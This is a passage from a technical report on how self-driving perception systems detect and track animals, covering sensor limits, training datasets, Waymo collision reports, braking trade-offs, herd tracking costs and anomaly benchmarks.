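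A detector for animals has to handle a far wider range of sizes than one for people. At 40 m, the lidar in the earlier example returns about 29 points from an adult but only about 4 from a cat 45 cm long and 25 cm high. Those 4 points could just as easily come from a plastic bag.

A moose is much easier to measure, but its heavy body stands on long, thin legs. As with the trailers in Florida, software may treat the gap underneath as clear road. This build also makes large animals dangerous to hit. *Computer Vision for a Camel-Vehicle Collision Mitigation System* (AlNujaidi and AlHabib, 2023) reports that a camel hit by a car tends to fall through the windscreen, and that up to 25% of camel collisions are fatal.

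An animal's outline changes more than a walking person's. A deer may be grazing with its head down, leaping or facing away. The detector tested in *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues, 2025) mainly missed deer that were largely behind vegetation or that stood with their backs to the camera, which hid the head and neck.

Most collisions with deer happen at dawn, at dusk or at night, when cameras receive little light. Even in daylight, contrast is low when a deer's fur matches the dry grass or tree trunks behind it. For example, if the deer has a brightness of 22 and the grass has a brightness of 25, the contrast is only 12%.

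Animals' movements are also hard to predict. Prediction software often relies on goals such as following a lane or using a crosswalk, which deer don't have. Assuming that the animal will keep its current speed and direction doesn't work well either. An animal that can accelerate at 5 m/s² could be 2.5 m from its predicted position after one second, compared with 0.5 m for the pedestrian behind the van in the earlier example.

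### Local species and missing labels

Drivers are likely to meet moose in Sweden, kangaroos in Australia, camels in Saudi Arabia, and cows and stray dogs in India. Training data collected in one country may therefore contain no examples of the animals that matter most in another.

The best-known driving datasets are of limited help in training systems to detect animals. KITTI and BDD100K, a large collection of American dashcam video, have no animal label. Neither does the Waymo Open Dataset, which has boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. nuScenes has a single "animal" label for all species, but its standard detection benchmark omits it. The American dataset Argoverse 2 has "dog" and "animal" labels, and the India Driving Dataset has an "animal" label. In training data without an animal label, any animals in the images count as background.

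General image collections contain more species. *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta, Chand and Kavati, 2020) used a detector trained on COCO, which has labels for cats, dogs, horses, sheep, cows, elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes. COCO has no labels for deer, moose, kangaroos or camels, which cause many more road crashes than some of the species it includes, such as giraffes. AlNujaidi and AlHabib describe an Australian team that generated kangaroo pictures with a game engine because it had too few labelled photographs.

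A car can brake for an animal without knowing its species, so a general "animal" label with an accurate size and position may be enough. The training images would still need to be varied enough for the detector to find unfamiliar species.

### Volvo's kangaroo problem

In 2015 Volvo sent safety experts to a nature reserve near Canberra to film kangaroos for a system that would brake for them automatically. Its earlier research in Sweden had covered moose, reindeer and cows, which are larger and slower than kangaroos. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos after 18 months of study. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told ABC in 2017 that a kangaroo looked further away in mid-air and closer when it landed. According to Just Auto, this happened because the software used the road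 surface as a reference point.

The error follows from the geometry of a camera that infers distance from where an object meets the ground. Suppose the camera is at height H above a flat road, and an animal's feet are at distance Z and height h. The line of sight from the camera to the feet drops by H − h over the distance Z. Software that assumes the feet are on the road extends this line until it reaches the ground, at a distance Z′. Because the slope is the same along the whole line,

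H / Z′ = (H − h) / Z

and therefore

Z′ = HZ / (H − h)

If the camera is 1.4 m high and the kangaroo is 40 m away with its feet 0.6 m off the ground, the calculated distance is 1.4 × 40 / (1.4 − 0.6), or 70 m. These figures are illustrative, not Volvo's. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 69 m to stop, so the kangaroo would seem to be just beyond the stopping distance when it is well within it.

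The error is 75% at any distance because it depends only on the heights of the camera and the animal's feet. A low hop of 0.2 m would make the same animal appear 47 m away. As the feet approach camera height, the calculated distance grows without limit.

The estimated speed can be even less accurate. The kangaroo takes about 0.35 seconds to fall 0.6 m, and in that time the calculated distance drops from 70 m to 40 m even if neither the car nor the kangaroo moves forward. Tracking software would then calculate an average approach speed of about 86 m/s, or 310 km/h. A tracker that rejects impossible speeds might discard the detections as errors.

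Volvo's cars also had radar, which measures distance directly, without relying on the position of an animal's feet. Neither account explains why the radar did not correct the camera's error. The radar may not have detected the kangaroo consistently, possibly because an animal's body returns a weaker echo than a metal car.

Many later systems do not rely on an animal's contact with the ground to estimate its distance. Lidar times a reflection from the animal itself, and a pair of cameras can calculate distance from the difference between their two views. Newer networks that estimate distance from a single camera use the whole image and often several successive frames. They could still learn to rely on ground contact if nearly all the animals in their training data are standing on the road.

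### High test scores and short warning distances

Thermal cameras record the heat a body gives off, so they work without light and camouflage does not affect them. Puppala and colleagues built a deer warning system around a cheap thermal camera with a resolution of 256 × 192 pixels. They attached the camera to a windscreen wiper because thermal sensors do not work well through car glass.

In one study, researchers collected about 40,000 images over four days in April 2025 in one neighbourhood of Mars Hill, North Carolina, and labelled the deer in 12,037 of them. They trained a YOLOv8s detector, a small network designed for speed, on 9,118 images and tested it on 910. Its precision was 95.4%, its recall 96.0% and its average precision 98.8%, counting a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes (IoU) was at least 0.5. Averaged over stricter IoU thresholds,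 average precision dropped to 77.6%, so the boxes were often slightly misplaced. The test images came from the same four days and neighbourhood as the training images, so these scores may not carry over to other places or seasons.

The researchers later returned to Mars Hill for a road test, where accuracy fell with distance. For each distance range, the table below shows their results and the highest speed from which a car could stop within the range's maximum distance. The speeds assume braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds for a car that brakes by itself, or 1.5 seconds for a driver who responds to a warning.

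| Distance to the deer | Accuracy in the road test | Highest speed, automatic braking | Highest speed, warned driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 ft (6 m) | 87–98% | 14 mph | 8 mph |
| 20–50 ft (6–15 m) | 83–88% | 26 mph | 17 mph |
| 50–70 ft (15–21 m) | 70–83% | 32 mph | 22 mph |
| 80–100 ft (24–30 m) | 65–75% | 39 mph | 28 mph |

The results varied beyond 100 ft (30 m). The system only warned the driver, and at 60 mph a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond covers 40 m before braking, so the car would already have reached a deer detected at 30 m. Puppala and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect a higher-resolution camera to extend the range. Their system also sends a radio warning to other vehicles up to about 1,000 m away, so it could help the drivers behind even when the warning comes too late for the first car.

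The thermal system's accuracy fell to between 75% and 80% above 90°F (32°C) because the deer stood out less from their surroundings, and sun-heated rocks caused false alarms. This weakness matters less at night, when the thermal system lost almost no accuracy but ordinary cameras were less than 60% accurate.

Evidence for other species comes mostly from pictures. For *Spot-the-Camel*, AlNujaidi, AlHabib and AlOdhieb (2023) collected 250 camel images from the web, taken in deserts, in captivity and on highways, and used them to adapt five existing detectors. The best, YOLOv8, reached an average precision of 88.1 out of 100 at an IoU of 0.5 and 63.2 over stricter thresholds. The weakest, SSD, scored 74.8 and 47.9. The researchers did not test the detectors from a moving car or report how performance changed with distance. Photographers usually choose a clear view of a camel, but a driver may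 first see one as a small, dark shape beyond the headlights.

Gupta and colleagues tested their detector in more realistic road conditions, using YouTube dashcam clips from countries including India, the United States and Australia. It found 83% of the cows and 86% of the dogs, with a precision of 87% and 84% respectively. Their software then tracked each animal and compared its movement with the lane. It flagged 84% of the animals that started outside the lane and later entered it. The researchers did not report how many seconds or metres remained at each warning, so it is unclear whether the warnings came early enough to be useful. They also list their test's small size as a limitation.

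### Waymo's collisions with a cat and several dogs

Waymo's collision reports to NHTSA can help separate animals the car did not detect from those it detected too late to avoid. But the reports describe what happened in a few sentences and rarely include when the car detected the animal. Waymo writes the reports itself, and NHTSA warns that they do not establish fault.

In May 2023, a Waymo car driving itself at 23 mph in San Francisco, with a test driver in the driver's seat, hit and killed a small dog. Guzman (2023), in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, reported that the dog had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that, according to Waymo, the system had correctly identified it. Waymo then simulated the crash using its model of a constantly attentive human driver and concluded that the collision was unavoidable.

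That conclusion is plausible. Even if a car starts braking after only 0.2 seconds, it needs nearly 10 m to stop from 23 mph, while a dog running at 8 m/s covers 2 m in a quarter of a second. But outsiders cannot check the conclusion without the car's data. The crash report, NHTSA's *Report 30270-5762* (2023), mentions neither the identification nor any braking.

The best-documented case is KitKat, a shop cat that a Waymo car killed in San Francisco's Mission District on 27 October 2025. Waymo told Mission Local (2025), a local news site, that the cat had "darted" under the car as it pulled away from a passenger pickup. In December, Mission Local (2025) published security-camera footage that contradicted this account. It showed that the cat had been under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched beside the tyre to coax the cat out, then stepped back, and the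 car drove off within seconds.

Waymo's report to the regulator is much closer to the video than to the company's first statement. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), the cat sat partly under the front right corner of the stopped car and moved further under when the pedestrian reached for it. The rear right tyre then hit the cat as the car left.

Late detection cannot explain this collision, because the car was stationary and could have stayed where it was. It is unclear from the report whether the system never detected the cat, or detected it approaching but stopped taking it into account once it was out of view. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that self-driving cars immediately forget anything that goes underneath them because they have no memory. That is too strong as a general claim, since tracking software can keep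 an estimate of a hidden object's position for a while, but it fits both this collision and the 2023 case in which Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman.

A human driver could not have seen the cat under the car either, but might have watched it walk there, or noticed the woman reaching under the car and waited to find out why. Software that had lost track of the cat could also have used the woman's behaviour as a clue. Waymo later said it had left her out of its first statement to avoid suggesting she was to blame.

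About a month later, another Waymo hit a small dog in San Francisco at 20 mph. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) places the dog in the car's lane but does not mention whether the system detected it or braked. NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026) describes a collision with a deer that ran in front of a Waymo travelling at 48 mph in Burlingame, California, and also omits whether the system detected the animal or braked. Neither published account gives enough detail to classify the collision.

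In other reports, the vehicle responded before the collision, so its system must have detected something. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-8612* (2024), a Waymo in Phoenix braked heavily for a running dog, which then hit the rear of the car's left side. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026), a Waymo in San Francisco slowed and steered left when a dog came out between two parked cars, but still hit it. NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026) describes a Waymo in Los Angeles that slowed for a domestic animal before hitting it. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026) describes a Waymo with a test driver on board that slowed for a raccoon on a Texas freeway before hitting it.

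These four detections came too late to prevent contact, but the software was not necessarily slow. To judge this, investigators would need to know when each animal first came into view, when the system detected it and when braking began. If the first two times are almost the same, the car could have avoided the collision only by driving more slowly beforehand.

Two Waymos travelling at about 30 mph hit dogs that were lying in the road, so sudden movement cannot explain these collisions. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9177* (2024) describes a small dog in San Francisco that another vehicle had apparently already hit. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9569* describes a dog lying motionless in a Phoenix lane at night. The software may have missed a low, still shape or classified it as safe to drive over. In the San Francisco case, a vehicle ahead may also have hidden the dog until the last moment.

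### Checking the count of 14

After the November 2025 collision, the No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* reported that Waymo cars had struck at least 14 animals since mid-2021, killing five. According to Newswav's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, these figures came from the San Francisco Chronicle, which used NHTSA data.

Individual crash reports support a figure close to 14. They show 12 Waymo collisions with animals from August 2022 to November 2025 and four more from January to June 2026. These counts are minimums because their source, Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, copies NHTSA's records only for vehicles that match the site's own lists. At least three of the 12 reports record a death.

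Small differences in counting method can easily change the total. Waymo coded the August 2024 collision with a dog in Phoenix as "Other", so a search for "Animal" misses it. For a collision with another dog, Waymo corrected this field only in a later version of NHTSA's *Report 30270-8632* (2024). Collisions can also be counted twice. A fatal collision with a dog in Phoenix appears in both NHTSA's *Report 30270-3841* (2022), filed by Waymo, and NHTSA's *Report 30531-3879* (2022), filed by the contractor Transdev.

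*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation by NHTSA staff, covers crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. It includes 19 frontal collisions with a pedestrian or animal in which the automated driving system was engaged. The percentages in one of its charts imply that about 13 of these involved animals. This estimate does not confirm the count of 14, because it covers all companies, includes only frontal collisions and spans a shorter period.

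### Whether to brake hard for a small animal

Braking to avoid an animal can endanger people. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10695* (2025) describes a Waymo in Paradise Valley, Arizona, that braked for a cat, touched it and stopped. The cat ran away, but an SUV hit the Waymo from behind, and another car then hit the SUV and a third vehicle. The crash set off at least one airbag. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13372* (2025) describes a Waymo in Phoenix that was slowing and changing lanes for a dog when a car hit it from behind. Its passenger went to the hospital with minor injuries.

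Stopping does not always save the animal. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10837* (2025) describes a Waymo in Los Angeles that began to brake for a dog, after which its test driver took over and stopped the car. The driver behind it swerved, clipped the Waymo and hit the dog in the next lane.

The risk of being hit from behind depends on how hard the car brakes and how closely the next driver follows. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, one second (13.4 m) apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond. If both cars brake at 7 m/s², the second hits the first at about 22 mph. If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the second still brakes at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by 6 m and they do not collide.

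But gentle braking requires earlier detection. With a delay of half a second, stopping from 30 mph takes about 37 m at 3 m/s² and 20 m at 7 m/s². If the car detects a cat 40 m away, it can protect both the cat and the people behind. If it detects the cat at 25 m, it has to either brake hard or risk the cat's life.

One argument against braking hard for a small animal is that the animal rarely threatens the people in the car, while a rear-end crash can injure several people. Passengers in either car are not to blame if the driver behind is following too closely. Swerving can be worse than braking hard, and Australia's National Roads and Motorists' Association advises drivers to brake for an animal without swerving.

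The No Kill Advocacy Center argues that the law should require self-driving cars to protect cats and other small animals. It says existing systems are designed only for animals large enough to damage the car. Waymo's reports of cars slowing for cats, dogs and a raccoon do not fit that description, but they do not show how consistently the cars respond.

Braking for a small animal may also protect a child. A few lidar points or a blurred shape may not be enough to distinguish a dog from a crawling child, and a child may be running after the dog. If the car were allowed to hit small animals, mislabeling a child as an animal would be much more dangerous.

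If a car with rear-facing sensors classifies the object ahead as a small animal with high confidence, it can brake hard when the road behind is empty and more gently when another vehicle is close behind. Hard braking is easier to justify for a large deer, moose or camel because the impact could kill the car's occupants.

### Why comparisons with human drivers are unreliable

Police records omit most collisions between human drivers and animals. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which road crews found five to ten carcasses for every collision in a police report. In Montana, crews counted 60,858 carcasses over a decade, while the highway patrol recorded 23,718 collisions.

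Reporting rules can change the numbers even more. In 2013, North Dakota limited its reporting requirement to crashes with injuries or deaths, and the annual count of wildlife collisions fell from 3,488 to 133. National estimates also differ widely. AlNujaidi and colleagues give 247,000 deer collisions a year in the United States, and Puppala and colleagues give 2.1 million.

Robotaxi companies have to report much smaller incidents than human drivers do. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, notes that California's reports on self-driving tests include crashes that cause far less than the $1,000 of damage at which human drivers typically have to tell the police. If a robotaxi company reported every collision with an animal and human drivers reported one in eight, the robotaxis would appear eight times worse even if the true rates were equal. Robotaxi records also have gaps.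 For example, The Frisc found that Waymo filed a report about KitKat with NHTSA but not with California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

Bello and colleagues tried to recover some of the missing crashes between human drivers and animals. They trained software on 4.9 million police records from four states to estimate how many crashes involved animals, using details such as the hour, the lighting and the number of vehicles. When they hid the animal label on half of Colorado's wildlife crashes, the software estimated that the hidden cases made up 1.89% of all crashes, compared with the true figure of 1.91%. The method worked less well across state borders. Software trained on the other three states estimated almost no animal crashes in Illinois, where the recorded share was 5.3%. The method also cannot find collisions that nobody reported, which probably include most of those with cats.

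Waymo's known rate of animal collisions is lower than the estimated US rate for deer alone, but the two are not directly comparable because Waymo drives mostly in cities, where deer are scarce, and its total is a minimum. Its 16 known collisions with animals over roughly 200 million driverless miles come to about one per 12.5 million miles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 2.1 million deer collisions would mean one per 1.6 million miles, before counting other species. A fair comparison would need human and robotaxi collisions on the same roads at the same times of day, with the same rule for counting small animals.

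## Several animals at once: computing time and missed individuals

Deer, cattle and sheep often cross roads in groups. A group is easier to notice than a lone animal, but the perception system needs more time to sort the extra detections and predict each animal's path. The software can also count two overlapping animals as one, or attribute one animal's movements to another.

### Which steps take longer in a crowd

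A typical detection network does the same calculations on every image of a given size, so it takes about as long to process an image of forty cows as one of an empty road. Later steps delete duplicate boxes, match the remaining boxes to existing tracks and predict where each object will go. These steps take longer when there are more objects.

Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, timed the YOLOv3 detector on 1,500 images with up to 50 objects each. The network's running time stayed constant, but the time spent removing duplicate detections grew roughly in proportion to the number of objects.

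The effect of the number of objects on computing time also depends on the detector's design. In *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2022) ran several detectors on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer with the same chip as one of the company's automotive boards. The two-stage detector Faster R-CNN proposes more regions in a busy scene, and the time it took to process the network's output had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of detected objects (1 would be perfect). For YOLOv3, which starts from a fixed set of candidate boxes, the correlation was 0.43. Faster R-CNN ran slightly faster in heavy simulated rain because it found fewer candidates, so faster processing can be a sign of poorer detection.

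In *Framework for Quality Evaluation of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors* (2023), Kloeker, Liu and colleagues replayed camera and lidar recordings from a junction in Beijing. Tracking time rose with the number of objects because the tracker handled them one after another. Detection time did not rise, but detection accuracy fell as the scene became more crowded.

These computers and detectors are now old, but the same pattern appears on newer hardware. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that in tests on the Jetson AGX Orin, the detector's time stayed within about 1% of normal as the number of detections grew, while the tracker's time rose. Computing time is less predictable for lidar networks because their workload depends on how much of the surrounding space contains laser points, which changes from sweep to sweep, according to *All You Need for Object Detection*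 (2025).

### Deleting duplicate boxes

Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicates, usually works like this:

1. Keep the box with the highest confidence score.
2. Calculate its IoU with every other box still on the list.
3. Delete each box whose IoU reaches a set threshold, often 0.5.
4. Repeat with the remaining boxes until none are left.

The number of comparisons is roughly the number of objects times the number of boxes. Suppose a detector draws 20 boxes around each deer, and the deer stand well apart. One deer requires 19 comparisons. Ten deer require 199 in the first round, 179 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,090, about 57 times as many as for one deer.

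In the worst case no boxes overlap, so the software never deletes any and has to compare every pair. For B boxes, that makes

B(B − 1) / 2

comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. Doubling the number of boxes roughly quadruples the work.

A herd alone rarely makes this step slow. If each comparison takes 10 nanoseconds, the ten deer take about 0.01 ms. With 1,000 boxes that do not overlap, the step takes 5 ms, but with 10,000 it takes 500 ms. Developers therefore discard low-scoring boxes before this step. *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026) warns that variation in its running time can still disrupt small computers that run on a strict schedule.

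### Matching boxes to tracks and predicting paths

A tracker predicts where each known animal should be and compares every prediction with every newly detected box. Five deer with five tracks require 25 comparisons, and 40 deer with 40 tracks require 1,600. The tracker also keeps the tracks of recently lost animals for a while, so there can be more tracks than visible animals when members of a herd keep blocking one another from view.

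The software then must choose which pairs belong together. A greedy method accepts the closest pair first, then the next closest. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall combination, but in the worst case its computing time grows with the cube of the number of objects.

In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured 3.27 ms per image for a camera tracker with about 20 tracks on a Jetson AGX Orin. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) compared several much slower trackers against a target of 10 updates a second, the rate of a typical lidar. Fast-Poly dropped below the target at about 45 detections and three others did so at much lower counts, but PedRefTrack still ran at about 15 updates a second with 75 to 80 detections. Even if the camera tracker's time grew with the cube of the object count, it would need only about 37 ms for 45 objects, well within the 100 ms the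 target allows. The choice of software and computer therefore matters at least as much as the number of animals.

Path prediction can take even longer, because many models consider how each road user affects the others. Five animals form 10 pairs, and thirty form 435. On a Jetson AGX Orin, *MAVEN-T* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that going from 5 to 30 road users raised the computing time of its compact model from 11.2 to 18.4 ms, and that of an older model, C2F-TP, from 48.7 to 84.1 ms. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) found that several models slowed only slightly as road users were added, though it ran them on a workstation graphics card.

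Preparing data for the model also takes time. *PRISA* (2026) describes a roadside lidar system that ran on a Jetson AGX Thor with 20 to 30 objects in view. Detection and tracking took 21 ms, path prediction, including data preparation, took 143 ms, and a final safety calculation took 30 ms. The total was 194 ms, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.4 m.

### What a delay costs on the road

At 100 km/h, an extra 50 ms of computing adds 1.4 m to the 69 m a car already needs to stop. This is only a 2% increase, but at a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car that would otherwise have stopped just short of an animal would hit it at about 16 km/h.

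*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured how long lidar detection takes in Autoware and in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The table shows the paper's processing rates converted into times, along with the path-prediction results from Duan and colleagues.

| Step | Fewer objects | More objects | Extra distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detection, Apollo | 95 ms (under 5 detections) | 118 ms (average) | 0.6 m |
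| Lidar detection, Autoware | 103 ms (under 5 detections) | 128 ms (average) | 0.7 m |
| Path prediction, MAVEN-T | 11 ms (5 road users) | 18 ms (30 road users) | 0.2 m |
| Path prediction, C2F-TP | 49 ms (5 road users) | 84 ms (30 road users) | 1.0 m |

The detection times come from a desktop computer. The object count may not explain the whole increase, since busy scenes can also differ in other ways. Large groups were also rare, with Apollo reporting more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 lidar sweeps.

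A small delay can have a larger effect if it makes the software miss a deadline. At ten sweeps a second, the software has 100 ms to process each one. If it takes 105 ms, it may have to skip a later sweep, which delays the next update by 100 ms. The car travels another 2.8 m in that time.

Pham and colleagues used a simulator to show how this can escalate. With eight vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, a car running Autoware changed lanes and reached its destination in 30 seconds. When the researchers added four more vehicles, the share of sweeps that took over 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped indefinitely. They traced the failure to the tracker, which lost some vehicles and then treated them as new ones without a history. This led to poor predictions, which made the car replan repeatedly.

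The tracker reportedly deletes a vehicle only after more than a second without a detection, or about ten sweeps. If the software skipped 23% of sweeps at random, the chance of it skipping any given ten in a row would be about 1 in 2.4 million. So either the slow sweeps came in long runs, or skipped sweeps were not the only cause. In a separate test on recorded drives, the software never lost more than two sweeps in a row, and the predicted paths changed little.

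Developers can partly make up for a delay by predicting where objects will be when the result is ready. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this on a Jetson AGX Orin and reached about 80% of the score the detector gets when processing time is ignored. Such predictions probably work less well for animals than for cars.

### How two deer become one

Non-maximum suppression treats boxes with a large overlap as detections of the same object. Suppose two deer stand close together. Their boxes are level, equally tall and 100 pixels wide, and one is 25 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 75 pixels of width and together cover 125, so their IoU is 75/125, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the software deletes one of the boxes, even though the network correctly detected both deer.

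For equal boxes of width w, shifted sideways by s,

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

so a threshold of 0.5 merges any two animals whose boxes are no more than a third of a width apart. A threshold of 0.7 would keep both deer. But a duplicate box 20 pixels away from the original has an IoU of 0.67, so it would survive too and add a deer that does not exist.

With five deer in a row, each 25 pixels from the next, the number of deer the software counts depends on which box scores highest. If the middle box does, the software deletes the boxes on either side of it and keeps three. If the second box from the left scores highest, it keeps only two. Scores vary slightly from image to image, so the count can flicker between two and three even when the deer stand still.

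This matters less for lidar software that compares boxes as seen from above. Two animals cannot stand on the same ground, so accurate boxes around them overlap little. However, animals hidden behind others may return too few points to be detected.

There is little direct evidence on herds. In a student project based on drone images, Mendu, Mendu and Sehgal (*Cattle Detection Occlusion Problem*, 2022) observed that existing methods missed hidden cattle. Their best detector had a precision of 61%, but precision does not measure how many animals a detector misses, and a drone's view from above differs greatly from a car's.

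### Softer suppression and limits on detections

Soft-NMS lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. Its simplest form multiplies the score by 1 − IoU. If the second deer has a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.6 with the first, its score falls to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A near-exact duplicate with an IoU of 0.9 drops from 0.8 to 0.08. A final threshold of 0.3 would keep the deer and remove the duplicate, but one of 0.5 would remove both. The method cannot distinguish a second deer from a poorly placed duplicate with the same overlap.

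The tracker can use the weakened box. Gu and colleagues explain that ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, lets low-scoring boxes continue an existing track but not start a new one, because a low score often means that an object is blurred or partly hidden. A deer that was clearly visible before it stepped behind another can therefore keep its track, but one that was behind another from the start may never get a track.

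Other detectors need no separate suppression step. During training, they learn to give each object one high-scoring box and to score extra boxes low. *GTR* (2026), which compares the speed of many detectors, lists YOLOv10 and YOLO26 as detectors of this type. Because they have no fixed overlap rule, these detectors can report both deer if they have learned to separate animals standing close together.

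Removing the step does not guarantee a faster result. *YOLO26* (2026) credits the design with lower delay, but *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026), a comparison for fish farming, found that YOLO26 had the longest total time of the versions tested, even though it spent the least time on processing after the network. The cause was apparently extra work elsewhere in the software.

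Many detectors also limit how many objects they can report. RT-DETR, which needs no suppression step, can report at most 300, and *GTR* set the same limit for the older YOLO models it timed. If a flock of 400 sheep fills the road, at least 100 are missing from the list. The car can still stop for the other 300, but the limit applies to the whole scene, so a partly hidden shepherd with a low score could be left out because the sheep score higher.

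Limiting the number of objects a system tracks carries a similar risk. The limit helps the software finish its computations on time, but Gu and colleagues note that a fixed limit may discard real objects in a dense scene. Limits are also meant to prevent an attacker from slowing a system down by faking a crowded scene.

### When tracks swap animals

An identity swap happens when the tracker assigns one animal's new position to another animal's track. Suppose two deer are trotting towards the road in single file, 2 m apart, at 5 m/s. With ten sweeps a second, each deer moves 0.5 m between sweeps, so its new position is closer to its own last position than to the other deer's.

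If the software skips two sweeps in a row, each deer moves 1.5 m before the next update. The rear deer is then 0.5 m behind where the front deer was at the last update. If the tracks are too new to have reliable speed estimates, a greedy tracker assigns the rear deer's position to the front deer's track. That track seems to have moved 0.5 m backwards in 0.3 seconds, so the software calculates that the front deer is walking away from the road at 1.7 m/s.

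A better matching method can avoid this mistake. The correct pairs are each 1.5 m apart, for a total of 3 m, while the distances between the swapped pairs add up to 4 m. The Hungarian algorithm minimizes the total distance, so it would match the deer correctly. So would a tracker that already had an estimate of the deer's speed and predicted each deer's position 1.5 m further on.

Some trackers also compare what objects look like, but this takes extra time, and deer in a herd look much alike. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) tested combinations of detectors and trackers on drone footage. Across these combinations, the effect of processing delays varied about three times as much for matching as for detection. With some slow detectors, the best tracker at 2.5 seconds between images was one that compared appearance, but at one second it was ByteTrack, which relies on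 movement and confidence scores. The intervals in a car are far shorter, so the exact crossover point does not apply to driving.

Missed detections make the choice of tracker more important. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* removed detections and made boxes less stable, and trackers differed more in accuracy as the damage worsened. A herd can cause both problems at once because its members hide one another and their boxes overlap.

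If the tracker swaps the identities of two deer, the error is most dangerous when one is standing still and the other is running, because the tracker may then assign the standing deer's history to the running one. The swap hardly affects the car when both deer are standing still or running side by side.

### Treating a herd as one obstacle

A car can stop for a herd without counting the animals. If twelve cows occupy the road from 60 to 75 m ahead, the car must stop within 60 m, whether the software has found all twelve or only the nearest few. The software could combine the cows into one blocked region with a single track. This would reduce the comparisons between tracks and boxes from 144 to one, and confusing one cow's track with another's would no longer matter.

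The software should combine animals into a single region only when they are too close together for the car to pass between them. If cows are grazing on both sides of a clear road, one box around them all would make the road appear blocked and could cause phantom braking.

Treating a group as a single region also gives poor predictions of movement when one animal leaves the group. If ten deer are standing 3.5 m from the car's lane and one starts running towards it at 8 m/s, the average speed of the group is 0.8 m/s. Software using this average would predict that the herd will reach the lane in 4.4 seconds, but the running deer would reach it in 0.44 seconds.

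Stragglers cause a similar problem after most of the herd has crossed. The region moves off the road with the main group, and the car may set off just as the last animal crosses.

A designer could use the combined region for braking while tracking the animals at its edges, especially those close to the car's path or moving differently from the rest. The region's predicted boundary should depend on the fastest animal heading for the road, not the average. This requires more computing than a single track but far less than predicting how every animal will affect every other.

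## Measuring failures on unfamiliar objects

A detector's score on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how it will handle a herd of cattle or a fallen wardrobe, because most test images contain neither. Researchers have therefore built test sets with unfamiliar objects on or near the road. Many of these test anomaly segmentation, the task of marking the pixels or lidar points that belong to something unfamiliar.

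### Objects placed on the road or pasted into images

The simplest way to photograph lost cargo is to place some on a road. For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) drove a car with a pair of cameras towards pallets, balls, tyres and other objects. They recorded 112 sequences in 13 street settings and labelled 2,104 images. They count 37 kinds of obstacle, while *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, lists 42 and groups animals and toys as "emotional hazards".

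The recordings come from housing areas, car parks and industrial estates around Stuttgart, so they do not cover motorways. Pinggera and colleagues treated objects less than 5 cm high as harmless and left them out of their results. They also labelled children and bicycles as unusual obstacles, although ordinary training data include both, and later users of the set usually remove those images.

For *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues pasted cut-out pictures of cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects into street scenes from Cityscapes, a widely used set of European street images. This produces many examples with little work, but they chose sizes and positions largely at random, so a cow may be the wrong size for its distance. A network could also score well by recognising the signs of pasting. To check for this, they added 375 relabelled images of real objects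 from *Lost and Found*. They also planned a new set of pasted objects every three months, so that developers could not tune their software to objects they already knew.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real pictures. Its RoadAnomaly21 set has 100 photographs from the web, with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object anywhere in the image. Its RoadObstacle21 set has 327 images with 31 kinds of obstacle, such as sleighs and tree stumps, on the road ahead. Scoring on RoadObstacle21 covers only the road surface and what is on it, so it does not test whether software notices a deer on the verge. The set includes some snow and darkness, but Chan and colleagues left 85 further images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their main experiments. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, which is designed to cover more kinds of weather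 and more complicated scenes.

### Rare objects found in recorded drives

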